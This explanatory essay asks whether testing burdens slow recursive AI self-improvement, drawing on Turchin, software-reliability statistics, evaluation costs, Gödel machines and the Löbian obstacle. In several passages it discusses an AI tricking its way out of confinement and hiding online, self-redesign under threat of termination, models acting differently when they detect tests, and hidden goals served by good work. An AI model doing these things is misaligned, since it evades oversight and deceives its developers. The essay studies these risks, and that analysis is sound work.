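# Can the burden of verification slow an intelligence explosion, and would moderately superhuman AI still be dangerous?

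## What is the argument?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems build better AI systems so quickly that capability rises far faster than before. Some writers on AI safety think that testing would slow it down. Before anyone can rely on a new system, someone has to establish that it is better than the old one and safe enough to use. The time, computing power and human attention this takes are called the verification burden, which these writers expect to grow steeply as systems become more capable. They also warn that an AI only somewhat better than people could cause a catastrophe, so slowing the explosion would not guarantee safety.

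The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. In an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and that "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

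*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) gave the argument the form in which people still cite it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's reasoning does not establish how long each round of design would take, which might be an afternoon or ten years, and the argument about testing is about that length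 of time.

Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which each improved AI helps make the next improvement. News reports in 2026 often use the term more narrowly. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, it means an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. On the broader definition, engineers who use one AI model to write the code for the next are already part of such a loop. The generation time is how long one turn of the loop takes, from a system to its improved successor. Whether the loop amounts to an explosion depends on how much each turn improves the AI and whether the generation time gets shorter or longer.

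### Turchin's draft

Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation, made the clearest early case for longer turns in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018). Turchin thinks the popular comparison between recursive self-improvement and a nuclear chain reaction is misleading. In a chain reaction, the rate of fission grows exponentially once each fission sets off more than one further fission on average, because more neutrons cause more fission. An intelligence score is only a measurement, so a higher score does not itself cause further increases. To get from one version of an AI to a better one, someone or something has to find out whether the new version really is better, and that takes time which a chain reaction does not need.

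He calls testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement, because the number of possible internal states of a system grows exponentially with the number of its variables. A more complex AI will therefore need "exponentially more testing" for hidden failures, or it will accumulate bugs with each generation and become unreliable. Tests to confirm improvement also take a lot of work, and he cites chess programs, where it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1% gain. He infers that performance may grow more slowly than the exponential curve of the chain reaction.

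The other half of Turchin's thesis is that an AI could still reach what he calls a "mild form of superintelligence" without any recursion, by collecting many ordinary improvements once. He counts about 30 places where an AI could become more effective, among them faster chips, more computers, learning, better code, money and extra copies of itself. He expects returns to diminish in each place, but he thinks gains in different places could multiply one another. His favourite example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that trained for several hours by playing against itself and became stronger than the best human players. It reached that level through learning alone, without designing a better version of itself.

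Turchin's text is an unpublished draft with no measured data for these claims. He did not record how long people spent testing successive generations of any system, or fit a curve to estimate an exponent. The chess figure comes from a personal communication with a programmer. He labels his estimates of the possible gains "guestimates" and warns that their total is not a meaningful prediction. He also mentions a model in which exponential growth in the necessary tests balances exponential growth in the AI's power, but he does not build it because it depends on many unknown parameters. The draft is best read as a set of hypotheses, some of which later work can check.

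### Five claims

The argument breaks into five claims, and each of them can be true or false.

1. *Testing needs grow steeply with capability.* A more capable system takes much more checking than its predecessor did. This could fail if the amount of testing depends mainly on the tolerated failure rate, which is the highest chance of a serious failure per use that one is willing to accept. That rate might stay where it is while capability rises.

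2. *The extra testing lengthens the loop.* More tests do not always mean more days, since developers can run many tests side by side or test one model while they train the next. It also matters how large a share of the loop testing had to begin with. Suppose a generation takes 100 days. If testing fills one of them, a tenfold increase brings the total to 109 days. If testing fills 50 of them, the same increase brings it to 550.

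3. *Neither automation nor haste removes the burden.* AI systems might do the checking themselves and get faster at it as they improve. Or the people in charge might decide to test less. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an edited podcast episode from a careers charity, Luisa Rodriguez describes the pressure towards haste: each model arrives sooner than the last, and less time remains to verify it before it helps to build the next. In her account the loop squeezes the testing, whereas in Turchin's the testing holds back the loop. Turchin's own remarks on haste pull both ways. An AI short of time could not prepare and test a radical redesign of itself, he writes, yet he also expects an AI that faces termination to be the likeliest to attempt one.

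4. *Moderate superiority is enough for a catastrophe.* An AI need not be far beyond all human opposition to do enormous harm. If this is false, and only a vastly superior system could bring about a catastrophe, then the early part of an intelligence explosion is fairly safe.

5. *So slowing the explosion does not remove the danger.* The dangerous level of ability may lie near the start of the process, or even before it, where a slowdown comes too late to help.

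Testing slows the intelligence explosion only if the claims about steep growth, longer loops and the failure of shortcuts are all true. Even if Turchin is wrong about every aspect of testing, a moderately superior AI could still be dangerous, and it would arrive sooner.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may first appear, because a slowdown could reduce the danger a good deal without removing it, for instance if people use the added months to build defences. Turchin allows for this when he writes that affecting the speed of self-improvement "may be one of the last lines of defense". He asks for other solutions because he thinks an AI could become a global risk without improving itself at all.

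### What a test may have to show

Testing can mean showing that a new system performs better than the old one, that it does not fail dangerously, or that it keeps the goals its makers intended, and the claim about haste looks different for each. Turchin names all three when he discusses how an AI would examine a successor it had built, which he calls the "parent and child" problem.

A performance test can easily miss a dangerous failure. Turchin imagines two AIs with about the same average score. One solves ten tasks out of ten at a difficulty of 100. The other solves nine out of ten at a difficulty of 110 and fails miserably at the tenth. He would put the steady one in a self-driving car and give the erratic one to scientists, who care most about peak performance. Nobody could tell them apart by their average scores alone, so checking for rare failures is extra work on top of checking for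 improvement.

Goals are even harder to verify, because a system with the wrong goals may perform well and make few mistakes. It also matters whose goals the system is tested against. Turchin writes about a successor's adherence to its parent's values. If the parent has already drifted from what its human developers wanted, a successor can pass that test and inherit the fault.

Only the performance test is necessary in every improvement loop. Improvement is a search among possible changes, many of which do not help, so the company or AI running the search needs some signal of which changes to keep. Without one, the successor may well be worse than its parent, and the next round then starts with a poorer designer. A developer who stopped measuring performance to save time would soon stop making progress.

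The process doesn't depend in the same way on tests for danger or for goals. A model that would do something disastrous once in a million uses can still write excellent code for its successor. So can a model with goals of its own, particularly if good work now serves those goals later. Skipping these tests does have consequences, as Turchin's remark about accumulating bugs implies, but only failures that interfere with the work slow the loop. Crashes and corrupted experiments show up as poor performance and somebody fixes them, while harm to people outside the loop need not slow it at all.

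Every developer therefore has to measure performance, but a developer under pressure can skip the tests for danger and goals. If measuring performance is the part of the verification burden that grows steeply, the explosion slows down whatever anyone decides. If the steep growth is in the tests for danger and goals, it slows down only where somebody insists on running them, and a rival who skips them goes faster.

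### What "moderately superhuman" means

A moderately superhuman AI is better than the best people in some fields, or equal to a very large team of them. Governments, companies and other AI systems could still stop it if they noticed in time and acted together. A superintelligent AI far exceeds the best people, alone or in organisations, in almost every field.

One example is a system with uneven abilities, which proves theorems and finds flaws in software better than any specialist but misjudges people and could not run a factory. Turchin expects early human-level AI to be similarly uneven, perhaps superhuman only at well-formalised tasks such as mathematics or strategy games. He thinks it could "already be a serious adversary" that could probably talk or trick its way out of confinement and hide on the internet, but could not create mature nanotechnology.

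The other example is 100,000 copies of an AI, each as good as a competent engineer, working day and night on one plan. Few human organisations could match the group, even though no single copy is superhuman. Turchin suggests that an AI could arrange thousands or millions of its copies into a "virtual scientific institute". He also gives reasons why such a group would be weaker than you would expect from its size. Running more copies in parallel typically brings logarithmic returns, so each doubling adds only about as much as the one before, and the copies might come into conflict with one another.

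Turchin's "mild" superintelligence is much stronger than either example. He has in mind a system equal to a billion people, a figure based on his rough guess at the total improvement. The claim that moderate superiority is enough for a catastrophe does not depend on that guess, because it concerns the less capable AI that he places earlier, above the human level but short of superintelligence.

### AI at the end of 2026

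The American developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best outside evidence on self-improvement is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, The Indian Express reported. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found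 most informative. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

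## How much more testing does a more capable AI need?

Turchin expects the need for testing to grow exponentially as AI systems become more complex. Much of this claim can be checked with fairly simple statistics. The amount of testing needed depends on what a developer wants to prove, and proving a small gain in performance takes a different calculation from proving that failures are rare.

### Proving a small gain

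Turchin asks for 10,000 or more chess games to confirm a 1 per cent gain, and gives the example of a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. Playing that many games takes about a day on a home computer.

A result like that is weak evidence. Suppose the two programs are equally strong, and ignore draws, so that each game is like a fair coin toss. Over 10,000 games the new version will win 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically stray from the average) of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50 games. So 5,050 wins is one standard deviation above the average, and an equally strong program would do at least that well about 16 per cent of the time. The usual standard of 95 per cent confidence requires a result at least 1.96 standard deviations from the average, which equally strong programs would produce in only one match out of 20.

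The same reasoning gives the number of games. Over n games, the standard deviation of the win rate is 0.5/√n. If the new version wins 50 per cent of games plus some edge e, that edge has to equal at least 1.96 standard deviations:

e ≥ 1.96 × 0.5/√n, so n ≥ (0.98/e)²

A win rate of 51 per cent (e = 0.01) takes about 9,600 games. A win rate of 50.5 per cent, as in Turchin's illustration, takes about 38,400. His figure of 10,000 is about right if "1 per cent better" means winning 51 games in 100, but about four times too low for the 50.5 per cent he gives. Because the formula squares the edge, halving the edge quadruples the number of games.

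Even these numbers are low. A program that really wins 51 per cent of its games will still fail the test about half the time through bad luck if it plays only 9,600 games. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, it needs to play about 19,600.

The formula doesn't depend on how strong the programs are. Confirming a one-point edge takes as many games between two weak programs as between the two best in the world. Gains therefore get harder to prove as capability rises only if they get smaller. Turchin expects diminishing returns, so this may well happen, but his expectation is a guess about future research and doesn't follow from the statistics.

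A developer can also get by with far fewer games by testing several changes together. Confirming a ten-point edge takes only 96 games, while confirming ten successive one-point edges separately takes about 96,000 for roughly the same total gain. But the combined test doesn't show the developer which changes helped and which did harm.

Most tests of AI models are much too small to detect a gain of one percentage point. *AutoformBench* (2026), for example, has 341 tasks in which models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of such work, the score of a model that solves about half of them has a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks helps somewhat, since both face the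 same hard problems, but random variation can still easily make small improvements undetectable.

### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough tests that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

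(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It means that n tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If the system fails once during testing, those numbers rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million.

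Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to assess as the cars get better, because failures become rarer.

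The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven about as far as the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reached its first million miles without a human driver in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Its total was 220.6 million by the end of March 2026 and more than 270 million by the end of June. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half. But Kalra and Paddock were asking how to demonstrate safety before the public uses the cars, and Waymo got most of its evidence by carrying the public.

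Federal data also list one death between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them.

Measuring the rate of more common crashes takes far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That implies about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to establish such a large difference. Even twice as many miles would reveal little about the fleet's death rate.

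Aviation sets stricter limits than road traffic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Testing is much faster if the system receives only one input per day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, which reduces the wait for a single copy to 1.32 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

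Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should give only even odds that it will run that long again, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore has to watch for a billion hours or start with very good reasons for confidence.

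Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They explain that engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

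One proposed way to reduce the testing is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment discussed by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

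A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts out not knowing how well a development method works. After n successes in n attempts, the observer can put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had built ten safe AI models in a row could put the chance that the eleventh is safe at 11 in 12. That is probably too high, because the formula treats each project as a repeat of the last, and the eleventh model may differ in some important way.

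A mathematical proof could in principle replace millions of tests. But a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application simple and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance.

### Does the need for testing grow exponentially?

The number of possible internal states can't be what determines how much testing people do. Turchin is right that this number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system with ten on-off variables has 1,024 possible states, one with 20 has over a million, and one with 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. But 300 on-off variables can store only about 37 letters of text, so even decades ago, nobody could test an ordinary program by going through all its states.

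Testers instead sample inputs of the kind the system will receive in use and count the failures. How many tests they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out and how confident they want to be. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in India as in Portugal, though India has far more people. If one AI model is a thousand times as complex as another, and the tolerated failure rate for both is one in a thousand, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough for either. Turchin's inference that exponentially more states require exponentially more testing therefore fails, at least for random testing. Elsewhere in his draft, he writes that checking whether a failure is rare may take thousands or millions of tests, and that number does depend on how rare the failure has to be.

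His claim is stronger if the aim is to find and remove every fault. A more complex system probably contains more faults, and the rarest ones take the longest to find. Testing every combination of features would also make the number of tests grow exponentially, since just 20 on-or-off features make over a million combinations. Testing every pair of features takes much less work. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 features, and doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

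The sample-size formulas are theorems that hold whenever the tests are independent and typical of later use. They imply that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure being ruled out, and with the inverse square of the gain being detected. They don't show that a more capable AI needs a lower failure rate or improves by smaller steps. Without evidence for one of these, it remains a conjecture that the amount of testing needed rises steeply with capability.

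### Why the need may rise anyway

The most likely reason a more capable AI would need more testing is that its failures could do more harm. Suppose a failure of the next model could do ten times as much damage as a failure of the current one. To keep the expected damage per use the same, its developer would have to cut the failure rate to a tenth, and confirming the lower rate would take ten times as many tests. If the possible damage rose tenfold with every generation, so would the number of tests, and after six generations the developer would need a million times as many. Testing would then grow exponentially, though not because of the AI's internal states. No one knows whether damage would grow like this.

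Heavier use has a similar effect. A system that handles 10 million requests a day and fails once in a million requests fails ten times a day. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a limit of one critical failure per billion hours, which sounds very strict for a single aircraft, still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If people use a more capable AI more widely, it will need a lower failure rate per use for the same level of safety.

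People choose how much risk to accept. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years before. But their earlier paper says that military equipment often has laxer safety requirements than similar civilian systems, because advanced technology also protects its users from the enemy. Developers in a race to build AI could reason the same way and accept a higher failure rate as the stakes rise.

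Longer tasks make each test more expensive. If a model can do work that takes a skilled person 16 hours, one-hour tests may miss problems that appear later. A developer who switches from one-hour to 16-hour tests must pay for 16 times as much machine time to run the same number. Someone also has to create the longer tasks, and METR already has too few for the best models.

Task length isn't the only thing that matters. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which has AI agents do the financial paperwork of construction projects, some of the tasks that were hardest for the agents are ones that people do quickly. The results also show why testers need to repeat a task. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67 per cent of single attempts but got only 38 per cent of the tasks right in all five attempts.

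A model that works in more fields needs tests in each of them. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, spread evenly over 20 fields, and sees no failures. With 150 tests per field, the rule of three only excludes failure rates above 2 per cent in any one field. Excluding rates above one in a thousand in every field would take 60,000 tests with no failures. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of fields, but it could grow much faster if the dangerous failures arise from combinations of skills.

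Extra tests may not solve the problem of unfamiliar conditions, because the formulas assume that the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers cannot use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. People will give a more capable AI work that no AI has done before, so testers can't know in advance what typical use looks like. The problem is worse if a model can detect when it is being tested, since it may behave differently the rest of the time.

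Above the human level, testers also lose their usual standard of comparison. Turchin points out that people have already solved most of the problems whose difficulty they know. He suggests that an AI could play against copies of itself. This works well in chess because the rules determine who has won, but no such rule decides whether a new theory of a disease is correct. Butler and Finelli observe that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computers had made very large test runs feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the testing equipment and the standard for judging answers. If judges wrongly flag one correct answer in a thousand, 3 million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms, and no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judges never recognise.

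### What evaluations cost

Published testing costs from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Running a leading commercial model five times on each of the 40 tasks in *CFAgentBench* costs an estimated $35 to $57. One evaluation on the cheapest test in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, costs $13 on average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 evaluations on that leaderboard at about $46,000, or $190 each.

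Testing agents on harder tasks costs more. One full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, can cost over $300 for the model and about $360 more for computing time. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that a pass through a related test that includes images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive model. A developer may need dozens of such passes to develop one system. *EarlyEval* proposes saving money with a program that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so that the tester can stop the run early. This seems reasonable for measuring performance, but a tester who stops a run early can't observe a dangerous failure that would have come later.

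*AutoformBench* gives the most detailed figures. Its 3,069 runs with nine models cost $125,606. Failed runs accounted for 62 per cent of that and cost an average of about $57, twice as much as successful ones. More than half of the total went on tasks that at most one of the models could solve. Testing near the limit of a model's ability is therefore expensive, though tasks that are expensive now may become cheap for later models.

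At the *AutoformBench* average of $41 per run, 3,000 tests under the rule of three cost about $123,000, which a large AI company could easily pay. Three million tests cost $123 million, for a single claim about one model in one field. These prices are for measuring performance, and a test for dangerous behaviour may also need expert judges and secure computers.

So far, benchmark prices don't show explosive growth. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of running benchmarks is rising even though the price of using a model of a given ability is falling. But the average cost of SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, even though a single evaluation of some models now costs thousands of dollars. Nobody runs these benchmarks to rule out one failure in a million, so we can't infer from their prices how much that would cost.

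### Total cost and elapsed time

An expensive test can still be quick if it runs in parallel. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand on tasks that take 16 hours each. The 3,000 tests this requires would take a single copy of the model 48,000 hours, or about five and a half years. Running 3,000 copies in parallel would take 16 hours, and the developer would pay for the same amount of computing.

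| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests | Machine-hours at 16 hours per test | Time with one copy | Time with 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,800 | 200 days | 16 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 48,000 | 5.5 years | 16 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 48 million | 5,500 years | 1.8 years |

A developer with more computers could shorten the last of these times too. But computers running tests can't be used for research on the next model, so testing may slow that research even when the tests finish quickly.

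Some tests take a long time no matter how many copies run in parallel. A failure that appears only after a month of continuous work takes a month to observe, unless the tester can speed up the work itself. Running 3,000 copies for 16 hours each won't reveal it. Butler and Finelli's calculation for parallel copies assumes a constant chance of failure, and they warn that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing. Physical experiments also limit how fast testing can go. A larger fleet of test cars covers more miles in a day, but it still has to wait until winter to be tested in winter conditions.

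Human judgement can be just as slow. The machines may finish in 16 hours, but if an expert needs an hour to assess each of the 3,000 results, 30 experts working eight hours a day need 12.5 working days.

Repairs also have to happen in sequence, because engineers can't test a repaired system before they know what to repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. If each of the first ten rounds of testing reveals a fault, the developer needs at least eleven rounds. At 16 hours per round, testing takes at least 176 hours, a little over a week, not counting the time engineers spend diagnosing and fixing the faults.

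## Can an AI trust the successor it builds?

Tests can only show that failures are probably rare, so the strictest way for an AI to verify itself would be to prove that each change is an improvement before making it.

### Self-improvement by proof

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program with two parts described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). One part interacts with the outside world, using whatever methods its programmers gave it. The other searches for proofs. The programmers also supply axioms, statements the program takes as given. These describe the computer, the program's own code, what the programmers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function scores possible futures, for example by the expected total reward over the rest of the program's lifetime.

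The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the program, together with a proof that running this code now gives a higher utility than leaving the program alone. Once the searcher finds both, the program runs the code. The rewrite can change anything, including the searcher. It can even replace the utility function, if the program can prove that the replacement is better by the old one's standards.

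Leaving the program alone means continuing to search, so its utility includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite passes only if making it now has higher utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms don't contradict one another. The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

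In practice, the demand for proof would bring such a machine almost to a halt. Checking a proof is quick, but finding one can take extremely long. The crudest method tries all possible proofs in order of length, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out programs that generate proofs, and in his simplest version it gives longer programs exponentially less running time. If programs are built from ten possible instructions and the right one is 20 instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the running time, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running it directly. At a billion steps per second, a computer needs over 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps. A Gödel machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would have to find the first proof with the original, slow searcher, unless its programmers had given it good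 guesses about where to look.

Many useful changes also have no known proof. Engineers who change how they train a language model can't prove that the new model will write better code. They train it and measure the result, and most recent progress in AI has come from changes of this kind. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry us because people can't do much without a proof either, but engineers have done a lot by testing instead.

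Small changes are easier to prove useful than large ones. In Schmidhuber's example, a robot that wants to avoid hunger has an empty fridge and half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can easily prove that it should set off now. A system that insisted on proof would therefore make mostly limited changes and avoid the radical redesigns that Turchin expects to bring the largest gains.

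### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof creates another difficulty when one AI builds another. Suppose that a parent AI and its successor both act only after proving that an action is safe. The parent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work out everything the successor will do, the successor would be no cleverer than the parent. Instead, the parent has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that all its actions will therefore be safe.

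Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, pointed out that the parent cannot establish that whatever the successor proves is true, if the successor reasons from the same axioms by the same rules. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Logicians write □S for "the system can prove S", which gives:

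□(□S → S) → □S

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" can also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, the system can therefore prove something false, even though the claim about provability seems harmless.

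The argument for the theorem uses a sentence about itself. Take any statement S, even a false one such as 1 = 2, and suppose the system accepts that if S is provable, then S is true. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L is the claim that if L is provable, then S is true. By combining L with the fact that L is provable, the system can prove S.
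3. The system accepts that if S is provable, then S is true. So S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 started from the supposition that L is provable and ended with S. They therefore prove "if L is provable, then S is true", which is L itself.
5. Since the system has now proved L, L is provable, and it follows from L that S is true.

A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could prove anything, including 1 = 2, so its proofs would be worthless.

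The parent AI is in the same position. Its successor uses the same axioms and rules, so if the successor can prove that an action is safe, the parent's own system can prove it too. By Löb's theorem, the parent can't accept the general rule that any action with such a proof is safe. It can read a particular proof and accept the conclusion, but if it has to read every proof, it gains little from building a faster successor. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same problem for a machine that rewrites its own code. The machine would need to know before the change that it will reason correctly afterwards, but it can't even confirm that it reasons correctly now.

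A parent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is free of contradictions. But each generation would then be able to prove less than the last. If the parent starts ten levels above the weakest system that is still useful, the line of successors ends after ten generations.

Logicians have found ways around the obstacle, but they have drawbacks. In one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's solutions, each system trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. The condition always holds, but no system in the chain can prove that it always will. The systems also come to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Another solution gives the agent an unknown number that falls by one with each generation, and the agent trusts its successor as long as the number is above zero. The number can be as large as you like, but it is unclear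 what the number would mean to the agent.

Weaver suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and proposes two new ones that avoid the problem.

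The Löbian obstacle matters only to an AI that demands certainty, and no current AI model acts only on proofs. Mathematicians rely on one another's proofs without a proof that mathematics is free of contradictions, and an AI could likewise treat its successor's proofs as very probably correct.

The best argument for demanding certainty is that small risks add up. If an AI modifies itself a million times, and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive every change is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. But an intelligence explosion may take far fewer risky changes. With ten generations and a 1 per cent risk in each, the goals survive about 90 per cent of the time. Some AIs and some developers would accept those odds.

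### What nobody can verify

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected many possible limits on self-improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he argues that a self-improving system may accumulate errors, and that almost every change makes a system better at some tasks and worse at others. In *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques* (2017), he argues that any person or program that checks a proof may be wrong, so every checker needs another checker. He concludes that verification can make us more confident but never completely certain.

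This is true, but it doesn't mean verification has to be slow or unreliable. Proof-checking programs such as Lean check every proof with a small core that many people can inspect. If the tolerated failure rate is one in a million, a checker that is wrong less often than that may be good enough, provided the formal description of the system is right.

Writers on the limits of verification also often cite Rice's theorem, which is easy to overstate. It applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

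Suppose you had a perfect method for determining whether a program will ever delete a certain file. You could take any harmless program, add an instruction to delete the file after it finishes, and apply the method to the result. You would then know whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect method for deletion can't exist either.

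But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints the number 7 can prove that it will never delete a file. A cautious developer could use a method that either proves a program safe or gives no verdict, and reject every program it doesn't prove safe. The developer would never approve a dangerous program, but would reject some safe ones. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its life.

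*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines a closer analogue of self-improvement, in which a method has to judge whether a proposed change would improve a given AI. The difficulty again comes from self-reference. A program can contain a full description of itself, so in principle someone could write a change that runs the judging method on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The paper concludes that better ways of estimating improvement can't solve this problem. Limiting the question can, for example by considering a finite number of proposals and evaluating each for a limited time.

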